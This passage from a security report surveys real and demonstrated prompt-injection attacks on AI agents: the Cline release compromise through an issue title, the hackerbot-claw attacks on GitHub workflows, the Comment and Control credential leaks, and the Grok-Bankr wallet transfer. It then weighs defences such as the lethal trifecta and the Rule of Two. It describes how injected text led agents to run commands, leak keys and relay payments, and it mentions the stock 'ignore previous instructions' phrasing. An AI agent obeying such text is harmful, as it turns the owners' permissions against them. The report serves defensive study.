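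He wrote that before the release, and stronger evidence has appeared since. Michael Bargury used Raptor, a forensic tool built on Claude Code, to search a public archive of GitHub activity. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports that he found a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January. The issue's title contained a prompt injection copied from Khan's test repository, which had been public all along. The account closed the issue within about five minutes, retitled it as a user error, and opened and closed more test issues until 31 January, the day the suspicious failures began. Khan has said the account isn't his and that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

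In an earlier post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury calls this issue the confirmed entry point. A successful prompt injection is by far the most likely explanation, but the public evidence doesn't quite confirm it. He shows that somebody sent the agent an injection, and the dates fit what followed very well. However, the code that the injection would have installed was gone by the time he looked, he presents no log of what Claude did with the issue, and he has to infer that whoever sent the injection also published the release 20 days later.

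Bargury also thinks the attacker was a bug hunter rather than a criminal, partly because the same account had just been probing a repository that another company had set up for such testing. That would explain the harmless payload. But neither Cline nor the people who downloaded the release had agreed to a test, so it still counts as an attack in the wild.

### A bot that succeeded with older methods

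Cline's agent was an unusual way into a build system. Later in February, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked workflows at seven projects, including some run by Microsoft and Datadog, and got in through flaws unrelated to language models. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) also treats it as autonomous. BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* (2026) refers to a particular GitHub user behind the bot, so a person may have directed it more than that description suggests.

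*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes each attack. Some of the workflows fetched code from a stranger's proposed change and ran it with the project's own permissions. Others copied the name of a file or branch into a command, so the bot hid its own command in the name. Programmers have known about both mistakes for years and know how to fix them. A workflow can pass a file name strictly as data, but a language model, as David C observed, has no such separation between data and instructions.

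Sharma's totals range from four to six successes, depending on what counts as one. Logs or the victims confirm that the bot's code ran at four projects. A long unexplained pause in a log suggests it also ran at Microsoft's project. At RustPython, a Python interpreter, the hidden command started but failed because of an encoding error.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security. With a stolen key, the attacker made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious editor extension. Someone had misused the key the day before the bot's pull request, so the bot may not have been the first to steal it. Aqua replaced its keys on 1 March but, like Cline, missed something. According to Aqua's timeline, the attacker got back in using keys that still worked and, on 19 March, published a malicious version of Trivy, this time with a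 harmful payload.

At Datadog the bot ran its code in a workflow that could write to both the repository and its pull requests, but the attacker only managed to add one branch with a harmless change. Hamsen and colleagues, who work there, explain that company-wide rules kept everyone from changing the main branch directly, restricted the labels that mark releases, and stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The workflow also had no access to important secrets. It could therefore reach much less than its listed permissions suggested, whereas Cline's agent could reach much more.

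### Four injections that Claude refused

The bot also tried prompt injection, twice on each of two projects. One of them, ambient-code, used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The bot submitted a change that replaced the project's standing instructions for Claude with orders to edit the project's front page, save the edit and post a comment approving the bot's change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and opened its review with a warning to the maintainers. The second attempt was subtler, presenting the orders as the project's own review policy, and Claude refused again.

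Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held in the whole campaign, but the workflow's limited permissions were a second one. Claude could only view changes, list issues and write comments, so it couldn't have altered the front page even if it had believed the text. It could still have posted the false approval. *GitInject* (2026), a set of live tests on build systems, highlights this kind of attack, in which the text of a proposed change targets the agent's judgement instead of its credentials. Limiting the agent's tools does much less to prevent this, because the agent's job is to give a verdict.

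The other two attempts most closely resemble the Cline incident. Datadog used a Claude agent to read new issues and assign each to a team. The bot opened two issues that told the agent, among other things, to label every open issue with the bot's name and to add the bot to the file listing the code's owners. Both times Claude identified the injection and ignored it.

Claude had followed Khan's title in every test but refused the Datadog issues. The models may differ, since Khan tested Opus 4.5 and Datadog doesn't name the one in its workflow. The texts were also very different. The Datadog issues openly told the agent to ignore all its previous instructions, as injections have done since 2022. Khan's title read like a routine message about a missing tool, and an assistant often does have to install something before it can continue. These results are what one would expect if Ye and colleagues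 are right that models mostly recognise text that resembles known attacks. Testing Khan's wording on Datadog's agent would help to separate the two explanations, but nobody has published such a test.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published demonstrations of attacks on three vendors' agents for GitHub. Guan called the method Comment and Control, a play on "command and control", the servers attackers use to direct malware. This method needs no such server, because the instructions arrive in GitHub titles and comments and the stolen credentials also leave through GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* covers the findings and the vendors' responses.

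| Product | Where the hostile text was | What the agent did | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Ran commands and posted credentials as a security finding or in the log | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Revealed a complete API key | Added protective instructions to the prompt, paid $1,337 |
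| GitHub Copilot Agent | Invisible comment | Searched for secrets and got past the network firewall | Classed it as a known architectural limitation, paid $500 |

The first two attacks start automatically. The Copilot attack requires someone on the project to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person won't see the hidden text.

OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows that run on outsiders' pull requests, so a project is at risk from strangers' pull requests mainly if its workflow departs from that default. The default does not cover issues, and Cline's workflow ran on strangers' issues with access to an Anthropic key.

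Guan was unimpressed by the repairs. Anthropic blocked the command that lists the programs running on a computer, so an attacker would now need different text, but the agent still has many more tools than a security review requires. Guan didn't attempt a full bypass after the change, so this is a judgement about the design rather than a test result. Google's agent also kept all its tools, and Google only gave it more instructions. Supabase had found that this kind of measure reduces the risk without removing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that none of the three companies published an advisory, which left people on older versions with no warning.

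A research paper from May with the same name, *Comment and Control* (2026), illustrates the kind of attack that such instructions have to prevent. In one of its examples, the hostile comment triggers the workflow, reports a believable bug, and ends with what appears to be the maintainers' procedure for diagnosing it. The procedure has the agent find its credentials and post them in a comment, using tools that the workflow allows. An agent that helps with bug reports ought to follow its maintainers' procedures, so to resist this attack it would have to notice that a stranger had written this one.

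### Hidden routes in other workflows

Cline's cache is one of several places where an agent can affect more than its listed permissions cover. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports 519 findings of workflows in which outside text could pass through a model into something more powerful. Of these, 93 were copies of an old template that GitHub had published. The model in the template only had to write a short summary of each new issue, but the workflow then pasted that summary into a command, so a stranger who could influence the summary could also influence the command. GitHub has corrected the template, but this did not fix existing copies.

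*GitInject* describes another such route. The standard step that copies a project's files onto the temporary computer also leaves the workflow's GitHub token in a settings file alongside them. An agent built on OpenAI's Codex could read that file, so read access was enough to expose a token with write access. The same injected text failed against a Claude reviewer, and a Gemini assistant was not exposed because its workflow didn't save the token. Not saving the token is an easy fix, but it doesn't protect credentials stored elsewhere.

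Checking who opened an issue can also fail. In June 2026 The Next Web reported flaws in the ready-made step from Anthropic that Cline had used to run Claude Code. In one variant, the attacker edited a trusted user's issue after the workflow had started but before Claude read it. The check passed because a trusted user had opened the issue, but Claude then read the attacker's text.

In August the security company Novee showed at the Black Hat conference that a single issue from an outsider could compromise repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all running the companies' default configurations. These were demonstrations, like Guan's, but the vendors' responses went further than in April. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Anthropic issued several patches and a public vulnerability number. Google rated its flaw 10, the maximum severity, and changed what its Gemini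 agent trusts when no person is present, even though the change was incompatible with existing set-ups. OpenAI's agent could rewrite its own file of standing instructions, so an injection at one stage of a workflow could persist into the next. OpenAI separated the stages and now tells developers to treat that file as untrusted.

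## Tokens taken through a public reply: Grok and Bankr, May 2026

On 4 May 2026 somebody used a public post on the social network X to take 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency token called DRB from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok. The method worked because an automated payment service treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Unlike whoever published the unauthorised version of Cline, this person did not need a stolen key or password.

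### Two systems and an unattended wallet

Grok, the AI assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly from its own X account when users tag it in a post. Bankr is a separate service whose bot, Bankrbot, carries out financial requests written in ordinary language, such as sending tokens to an address. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, Bankr creates a wallet for X users when they interact with the bot, and they can then manage it by posting commands. In effect, Bankr treats a command posted from the owner's X account as the owner's.

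That rule can work for people who write their own posts. But Grok's account also had a wallet, and strangers largely determine what Grok posts.

The wallet's money came from trading fees on a token that Grok had named. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) describes how a user asked Grok on 7 March 2025 to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr. A share of every trade went to Grok's wallet because Grok counted as the token's creator. Within three days DRB had a market value of $38 million, and by 14 March the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in fees.

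Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, says nobody at xAI administered this wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". Bankr also says it holds neither the funds nor the keys, but its software could make the wallet sign a transfer, which was all the attack required.

Peaster reports that the wallet had already lost money on 7 March 2025, when a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) in trading fees. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok, and 0xDeployer announced that this was to protect Grok's future fees. ForkLog instead attributes the change to the 17 tokens that users had launched with Grok's help, and doesn't mention the loss. The announcement fits Peaster's explanation better. 0xDeployer also told the news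 site The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet", in an article that CoinGlass republished as *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*. Bankr therefore knew about the danger 14 months before the larger theft.

### The transfer, stage by stage

The usual account of 4 May 2026 has four stages:

1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a token that works like a membership card. It reportedly widened what the wallet could do, including making transfers without manual approval.
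2. The attacker addressed a post to Grok, reportedly in Morse code with other odd formatting mixed in. It contained a payment instruction.
3. Grok decoded the post and published the result in plain English, with a tag that alerted Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot read this as a payment request from Grok's account and sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to the attacker's address.

The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately. The attacker's X account disappeared within minutes, and by then somebody had deleted the original post, which nobody had saved. The evidence is therefore stronger for some parts of this story than for others.

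| Part of the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 3 billion DRB moved from Grok's wallet to the attacker's address | Public ledger |
| A prompt injection made Grok issue the transfer instruction | Bankr's statement |
| Bankr had once ignored Grok, but a rewrite dropped the block | 0xDeployer's statement; reports from March 2025 confirm the original block |
| 80% of the funds came back | 0xDeployer's statement |
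| The membership token widened the wallet's powers | Reconstruction by X users and news outlets |
| The original post was in Morse code | Reconstruction from other posts |

The ledger is the public record of all transactions on Base, a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives the transaction's identifier and block number, 45543997. The ledger entry proves that the payment happened, but not what caused it.

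John mentions Morse code only as a technique known from similar attacks, because the exact text is lost. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives Morse code as the reported method, based on other people's posts, and says its reporters could not see the original. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly". It adds that the user asked Grok to pass the translation to Bankrbot, which would mean Grok did slightly more than translate the message. Grok later posted that a prompt injection had hit its wallet, but this is weak confirmation, since a chatbot may repeat what others have written.

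If the Morse code was real, it might have hidden the instruction from Grok's safeguards. It would also have kept a readable command out of the attacker's own post, so that Bankrbot first read the command in Grok's reply. Peaster doesn't mention any code in the March 2025 incident, so the disguise may not have been necessary.

The role of the membership token is also uncertain. BeInCrypto and John write that the attacker gave it to the wallet, whereas CryptoSlate writes that the attacker identified one already there. A gift is plausible because anyone can send a token to a public address without the recipient's consent. In March 2025, before Bankr launched its membership programme, a user extracted ether from the same wallet, so transfers did not require membership then. Bankr may have restricted them to members later.

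If the unsolicited gift did have the reported effect, this attack was unusual because a stranger could expand the wallet's permissions. In the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, the attacker used permissions that the owner had granted. CryptoSlate suggests a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities, which would have given someone a chance to question the gift before any post appeared.

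### What the tokens were worth, and how most came back

Reports give the same number of tokens but different values for them. CryptoSlate gives roughly $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts the loss at roughly $150,000 in one place and the value at the time of the transfer near $174,000 in another. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, gives $150,000 to $200,000. At $174,000, each of the 3 billion tokens was worth about six thousandths of a cent. The price of such a token can change within hours, and selling that many would tend to push it down, so the attacker may have received less than the quoted values.

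No bank can cancel a token transfer. Once a wallet has signed and broadcast the payment, recovery depends on the recipients, public pressure or the police, according to CryptoSlate. By contrast, someone whose browser assistant pays a fake shop by card can dispute the charge. Cline could replace its unauthorised release within hours, but Bankr had no equivalent way to undo the transfer.

0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had been returned and the DRB community would discuss the other 20%, which some reports described as an informal reward for finding the flaw. By CryptoSlate's valuation, that 20% was worth $31,000 to $40,000, though it isn't clear whether the percentages refer to tokens or to their value after the sale. The DRB Task Force, a group that disputes Bankr's version, called the incident outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had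 obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, safeguards contributed little to the recovery, which would probably have failed against someone who hid their identity better.

Compensation is one alternative to recovering the money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider deposit money in a blockchain contract and promise that the agent will follow certain rules. A rule might forbid payments above a fixed amount or to anyone outside an approved list. Software records each of the agent's tool calls. If a user reports a violation and a verifier confirms it from the record, the contract pays the user from the deposit.

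Such a rule depends on the recipient and the amount, so it would apply to the DRB transfer regardless of what had led Grok or Bankr to make it. Hua and colleagues ran their system on Base, the network where the theft took place. In benchmark tests, it detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. It missed many of the others because the information it needed, such as whether a user had agreed to an action, was only in the conversation. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record such information separately, the detection rate rose to 79.8%.

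However, this scheme would fit Grok's wallet poorly. A registered claimant has to notice the violation and file a claim, and Grok's wallet had no administrator to do that. The deposit also has to be large enough, because a fixed payout might cover a small purchase but only a little of a six-figure loss.

### The block that a rewrite dropped

0xDeployer says the theft was possible because Bankr's developers did not carry over a hardcoded block when they rewrote the agent. The block had made the earlier version ignore Grok's replies, to prevent one language model from passing a prompt injection to another. The block and its purpose are well documented, but 0xDeployer is the only source for how it was lost. There is little reason to doubt the explanation, though, because it is embarrassing for Bankr.

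The block was crude but suited to the problem. It checked which account had posted a command, so an attacker could not get past it with Morse code or any other wording. It was also easy to leave out of a new version by mistake, because no one would notice until someone tried the attack again. A routine test that sent the new version a payment request from Grok's account would probably have revealed the omission.

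After the theft, Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok's account. Reports also list three optional controls for people who run agents with wallets:

- restricted permissions for API keys, which let other programs use a Bankr account;
- an allowlist of internet addresses from which someone can use a key;
- a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X for a particular account.

BeInCrypto describes these as new, but CryptoSlate writes that they already existed and that 0xDeployer only drew attention to them. At least some of the restrictions on keys probably did exist before, since CryptoSlate already cited Bankr's documentation for them when it covered the theft. Bankr's *Safety & Access Control*, a guide for developers, describes one of them, a read-only key that lets an agent check balances and prices but removes its tools for transfers and trades.

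Restrictions on keys would not have protected Grok's wallet, because the command arrived as a reply on X. The block on Grok would have stopped it, and so would the switch, if somebody had turned it on. Blocking Grok by name does not protect other accounts with Bankr wallets, which may also post text that a model wrote at a stranger's request.

Limits on the wallet itself apply wherever a command comes from. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated help page, lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The transfer moved tokens worth $155,000 to $200,000 at once, so Bankr must either have introduced these limits later or not applied them to Grok's wallet. Owners can also pause all transactions, block unusual kinds of contract calls, or restrict transfers to an allowlist of recipients, which is off by default.

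CryptoSlate goes further, proposing that the assistant only prepare a payment and the owner approve it in a different program. This would make Bankr much less convenient, since its appeal is that users can pay someone by writing a post. It would also have made Grok's wallet unusable until a person at xAI took charge of it, which might have been the right outcome.

### Which assistant the attacker exploited

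Grok read the stranger's text but had no payment tool of its own. Bankrbot could move the money, and it received what looked like a plain request from the account that controlled the wallet. Neither program had to malfunction obviously, because Grok turned a coded message into English, a normal request for a chatbot, and Bankrbot carried out a payment command, which is its purpose.

The text gained authority when it passed from Grok to Bankrbot. In Grok's prompt, it was a request from an unknown user. Once Grok published the translation, the request carried Grok's name, and Bankrbot had no indication that someone else had written it. Bankr's rule did not distinguish between what an account quoted or translated and what its owner wanted. Roles such as "user" and "tool result" could not help either, because they exist only inside one system's prompt and are not attached to a public post.

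The attack was an indirect prompt injection against Bankrbot, because the attacker's instructions reached it through a reply that Grok had written. It was hardly one against Grok, since the attacker was Grok's user at that moment and made the request directly. Bankrbot is therefore better described as the assistant the attacker exploited, and Grok as the route to it.

Grok seems closer to Hardy's confused deputy. It held authority over the wallet through its account name, and a stranger supplied the instruction. But unlike Hardy's compiler, Grok had received that authority from another company. Bankr had decided that posts from Grok's account could move money, so a list of Grok's own tools would not have revealed the risk. To be safe, xAI would have had to know about every outside service that treats a post on X as a command. CryptoSlate suggests filtering Grok's replies for text that resembles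 such commands, but the filter would need updating whenever a new service appeared, whereas Bankr already knew which account it was dealing with.

Meta's Rule of Two is easy to misapply here for the same reason. Each system, considered alone, could seem to have only two of the three properties. Grok processed untrustworthy posts and communicated publicly, but its own tools gave it no access to the wallet. Bankrbot could access the wallet and change its balance, but its designers could regard a command from the owner's account as trusted input. Together, connected through X, the two systems had all three properties, and nobody approved the payment.

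Better models might have prevented the transfer. Wang and colleagues recreated the relayed transfer offline, and none of the five current models they tested repeated it in the main runs, though Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, did. They conclude that current models no longer make this mistake, but in most scenarios their main runs gave each model only three attempts. Even 15 attempts without a harmful transfer would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. They also had to fill gaps in the public reports, including the missing post, with neutral assumptions.

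## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the nine main cases, a stranger's text reached an assistant that held somebody else's permissions. The cases differ in what the assistant could do with those permissions and in how the attacker profited.

| Case | What the assistant read | What it could reach | How the harm came out | Did a person approve the harmful step? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
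| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | An outsider's email | The employee's mail, files and chats | An image address, relayed by Teams | No | Demonstration |
| Superhuman | An outsider's email | The user's mailbox | An image address that submitted a Google Form | No | Demonstration |
| GitHub connector | A stranger's issue | All the owner's repositories | A public pull request | Not reported; the program asks by default | Demonstration |
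| Supabase connector | A customer's support ticket | Every table in the database | A message in the attacker's own ticket | Not reported; the program asks by default | Demonstration |
| Comet | A Reddit comment | Every site where the user was logged in | A reply on Reddit | No | Demonstration |
| Claude Cowork | A document the user had found online | The folder the user had chosen | An upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | No | Demonstration |
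| OpenClaw (Varonis' test) | An email from a false colleague | Mail, customer records, cloud credentials | An emailed reply | No | Demonstration |
| Cline | The title of a stranger's issue | A temporary computer and a shared cache | A stolen key, then an unauthorised release | No | In the wild; the injection is very likely but unconfirmed |
| Grok and Bankr | A stranger's post, then Grok's reply to it | A cryptocurrency wallet | A token transfer | No | In the wild |

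No published account describes a person approving the harmful step. This is only weak evidence that requiring approval would have prevented the harm, because researchers who want a clear demonstration tend to choose a set-up in which nobody intervenes.

In all seven demonstrations the attacker obtained private data, whereas both attacks in the wild ended with a change (a published release and a payment). Two cases are too few to establish a tendency. People also notice a strange release or an empty wallet sooner than a copied mailbox, so the public record would overrepresent such changes even if real attackers stole data just as often.

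### Testing the lethal trifecta

All seven demonstrations fit the lethal trifecta: each assistant had access to private data, read text that an outsider could write, and had a way to send data out. The fit is much easier to see afterwards, because an owner checking for the trifecta in advance would have had to recognise the route by which data could leave. Only in the OpenClaw test was that route obviously a way to send something. In the other cases it was a picture in an answer, a proposed change to the owner's own project, a message in a support ticket, a reply in a public discussion, or an upload to the company that made the assistant.

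Cline fits less well, because no single program in its build system had all three parts of the trifecta. The sorting agent read strangers' text but could not read the publishing keys. The release workflow had those keys, but it read no issues and contained no model. The three parts came together only when the cache connected the two programs.

The token transfer does not fit Willison's rule at all, because the attacker learned no secret. The ledger already showed what the wallet held, and the attacker did not obtain the wallet's signing key. Willison accepts that his rule has this limit.

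*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a compiler checks an agent's code before it runs. The paper draws a broader division, holding that a harmful injection must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger an action outside the agent's permissions. The transfer was clearly an action, but it doesn't quite match this wording either, since Bankr had built its bot to send tokens and this payment was wrong only because of who had asked for it.

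### Counting permissions under the Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two covers the transfer because the instruction came from a stranger (A), a wallet is a sensitive system (B), and a payment changes state (C). However, Grok and Bankr have all three properties only if the two companies' programs are treated as one system. The rule also covers the seven data leaks, where all three properties were present and nobody effectively supervised the assistant.

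Cline's case is harder to classify. Its agent processed untrustworthy input, since any GitHub user could open an issue, and it could change state by running commands and writing on issues. It is less clear whether the agent had access to anything sensitive. Willison (2026) noted that the workflow had no access to important secrets such as the publishing keys, which limited the damage an injection could do directly. A maintainer who reasoned this way would have counted two properties and let the agent run unsupervised. The design also resembled one that Meta recommends, in which an agent is confined to a test environment, because Cline's agent worked on a temporary computer that GitHub then discarded.

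Counting the cache, through which an attacker could reach the publishing keys, raises the count to three. But the cache did not appear in the agent's own settings, and when GitHub changed how it clears caches, an agent already installed would have become more dangerous without anyone editing its permissions.

A stricter reader could also have counted three properties by treating the key that Cline used to pay for Claude as sensitive access. The workflow exposed this one secret directly, although Khan points out that the real risk lay elsewhere. Counting the key gives the right answer for Cline. But many agents of this kind run in an environment that holds a key to their own model, so nearly all of them would have the sensitive-access property, and the rule would hardly distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one.

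David C passes on a simpler test from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger on GitHub may open an issue but may not run commands on Cline's build computers, so the agent fails this test without anyone needing to trace the cache. The test is severe, however, because an assistant that summarises forty emails would have only the privileges that all forty senders share, and in most mailboxes they share none.

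### The patterns that recur

In at least four cases, the assistant had more access than its task required. The GitHub owner asked about issues in one public game repository, but her token also gave access to all her private repositories. The Supabase developer wanted only tickets, but the service role could read every table. Comet could open the user's mail while summarising a public discussion, and Cline's agent could run commands although its job was to sort and answer issues.

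Convenience explains some of the broad access. GitHub gives the example of a developer who needs only two of its connector's tools, one for reading a file and one for reading a pull request. Before December 2025, the developer had to switch on two groups containing 27 tools to get those two. GitHub then let developers select tools individually, and presented the change mainly as a way to keep prompts short.

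Narrower permissions would have helped less with Superhuman and Cowork. Superhuman needed access to recent mail to summarise it, and the Cowork user had chosen the folder she wanted analysed. In both cases, as in EchoLeak, the weakness was that data could leave through a permitted service that an attacker could also use. Anyone can create a Google Form or open an account with Anthropic, and Teams would fetch an address the attacker chose. The designers had approved each address based on who ran the server, which did not determine who would receive the data.

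The GitHub, Supabase and Comet attacks worked in much the same way, but without an allowlist. The attacker picked a place where the owner could write and the attacker could read, such as a public pull request, a support ticket or a Reddit discussion.

Authority also passed from one system to another. Bankrbot treated a post from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner. Cline's release workflow treated cached files as the project's own, and Perplexity accepted a code from the user's mailbox as proof that she was logging in. Each receiving system checked something real, but the check did not establish who had started the request.

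There is less evidence of protections being lost in a redesign. Bankr is the only clear example among the nine cases, because a rewrite dropped the block on Grok's replies. Cowork is similar in that it was a new product that inherited an unfixed weakness from an older one (Security Boulevard, *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, 2026). In both cases, someone at the company knew about the danger before the new version appeared.

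### Removing one element at a time

If the combination of permissions and untrusted text causes these attacks, removing either one should stop them. Wang and colleagues tested this by building two versions of each incident, one with the reported cause and one meant to be identical except for that cause. For prompt injections, they replaced the hostile text with neutral text of the same length in the same place.

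In five of these pairs, including one based on Comet, the older model GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of its ten sessions with the hostile text, and in none of 100 sessions without it. Harm also depended on whether data had a route out of the product. Eleven replications at first produced no harm because the public reports omitted some detail of the product, which in four cases was a chat window that loads images. With the missing details restored, 8 of the 11 produced the harm.

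In a smaller case, two skills that weren't malicious became dangerous when combined. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an agent with one skill for reading Outlook mail and another for sending email to anyone. The user asked it to check her mail and deal with whatever was needed. One message was from an attacker posing as a business partner, and the agent sent the attacker data. Someone who reviewed the skills separately would probably have approved both.

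Even with this combination, an attack works only if the model follows the attacker's text. In the replications of EchoLeak and the GitHub attack, no model that Wang and colleagues tried took the reported step, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called the requests attacks. Both attacks had been public for more than a year, so the models may have learned to recognise them. Across all 108 replications, differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained only 2%. However, many of the replicated incidents involved no attacker, and the models differed most in how they handled untrusted instructions.

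Nobody has run the same experiment on all nine cases using the victims' or testers' original setups, so the answers below are mostly inferences from how each attack worked.

| Case | Element removed | Would the attack still have worked? | Useful function lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outsiders' email as a source for answers | No | Answers that depend on suppliers' or customers' mail |
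| Superhuman | Images in answers | Yes, because the assistant could also open web addresses | Pictures in answers |
| GitHub connector | Access to private repositories | It could have posted nonsense but leaked no private code or plans | Work that spans public and private projects |
| Supabase connector | Permission to change the database | Not by this route | Correcting data and replying to tickets |
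| Comet | The user's logins | No | Nothing for a public summary; mail and shopping for other tasks |
| Claude Cowork | Uploads with another customer's key | Not by this route | Almost nothing |
| OpenClaw | Sending to a new address without approval | Only if the owner approved the reply | Unattended replies to new contacts |
| Cline | Permission to run commands | Probably not | Some automatic investigation of bugs |
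| Grok and Bankr | Bankrbot's acceptance of Grok's replies | No | Grok's use of a wallet that nobody at xAI managed |

Superhuman is the exception, because its assistant had two ways to send data out and removing images closes only one. An "element" in the trifecta has to mean every outward channel, not just the one an attacker used. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives this problem a general form, although it addresses a different threat, hidden instructions that lie dormant in an agent until something triggers them. It looks for "cut sets", which are groups of controls that together block every route to the harm.

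How useful an assistant remains after an element is removed depends mainly on whether the job needed that element. Cowork's users had no reason to upload files to a stranger's account, so Anthropic could block such uploads with almost no loss to them. Summarising a Reddit discussion did not require logins either, and Meta's example of a safe research assistant uses a browser without any. An email assistant loses something people want whichever element is removed. Meta's three versions of one read mail only from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

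Reading strangers' text was also the whole purpose of Cline's agent. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, suggests how an agent could still do part of the task. In this design, the agent sorts bug reports without reading them. A fixed program gives each report to a separate model, which has no project files or network access, and asks whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and counts any other reply as "unclear".

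A malicious report could then cause a wrong classification but could not make the sorting agent install anything. However, the separate model could not write the reporter a helpful reply, and Cline wanted its agent to write first responses too.

### Were these just ordinary software flaws?

The best reason to doubt that these cases form a category is that any competent security engineer could have come up with many of the repairs. Reddy and Gujral match EchoLeak's steps to established lists of web flaws and security controls. The step through Teams, for instance, is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address. Superhuman's allowlist was too broad, Anthropic had not checked whose key an upload carried, and Bankr had lost a check on who was giving the order.

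Cline and Khan both say the individual techniques in the Cline attack were already known. Khan adds that another company, Aikido Security, had publicly described the same mistake in setting up such agents. The bot hackerbot-claw later broke into several build systems through old flaws, without needing to deceive a model. On this view, broad permissions made the damage worse, but careful engineering would have prevented it and eventually stopped it.

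In June 2025 Willison listed 14 products and features from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others that similar attacks had affected between April 2023 and February 2025. The makers had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. These fixes mostly didn't stop attackers from getting malicious instructions to the assistant through the content it read.

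The pattern has also recurred within a single product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found, encoded as invisible characters, into a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak six months later, and SearchLeak followed in 2026.

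PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack on Google's code editor soon after its launch in November 2025. Instructions in a technical blog post made Antigravity start a browser agent and leak credentials and private code. According to Willison, Google already listed data theft through prompt injection among Antigravity's "known issues", which it was working to fix but did not reward researchers for reporting.

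Recurrence alone doesn't settle the argument, because ordinary flaws recur too. David C recalls that attackers exploited SQL injection for more than a decade, with a peak around 2010, even though programmers could prevent it. Some of the repeat incidents with AI assistants were just as avoidable. Codex leaked email through Google Forms months after Superhuman's identical problem became public. Amazon, by contrast, had dealt with one such leak by no longer displaying links in its business assistant's answers.

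A repair that separates commands from input protects a database for good, but a language model allows no such separation, so each new tool or display feature can make it vulnerable again. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, makes this point about OpenClaw, calling the trifecta there "not a bug in the traditional sense". OpenClaw's model processes untrusted text in the same part of the system that holds the tools for controlling the computer, with no barrier between them.

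Khan's account of Cline suggests how the two views are compatible. The shared cache was an ordinary weakness, but an outsider normally had to contribute code or take over a maintainer's account to exploit it. The agent gave anyone who could write an issue title a much easier way to exploit it.

The objection is weakest for the GitHub and OpenClaw cases. Invariant Labs found no fault in the connector's code and stresses that the attack works even when every tool is trustworthy. In Varonis' test, the mail service delivered Dan's message correctly, and the assistant used permissions it was meant to have. Neither case had a faulty component to patch, so a fix would have meant changing what the assistant was allowed to do.

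## How often these attacks succeed, in the field and in tests

People wrote up the nine main cases because the attacks had worked, so the cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues studied this question by counting public reports of incidents involving agents and by rebuilding many of those incidents offline to see whether recent models would do the same harm again.

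### From news reports to controlled experiments

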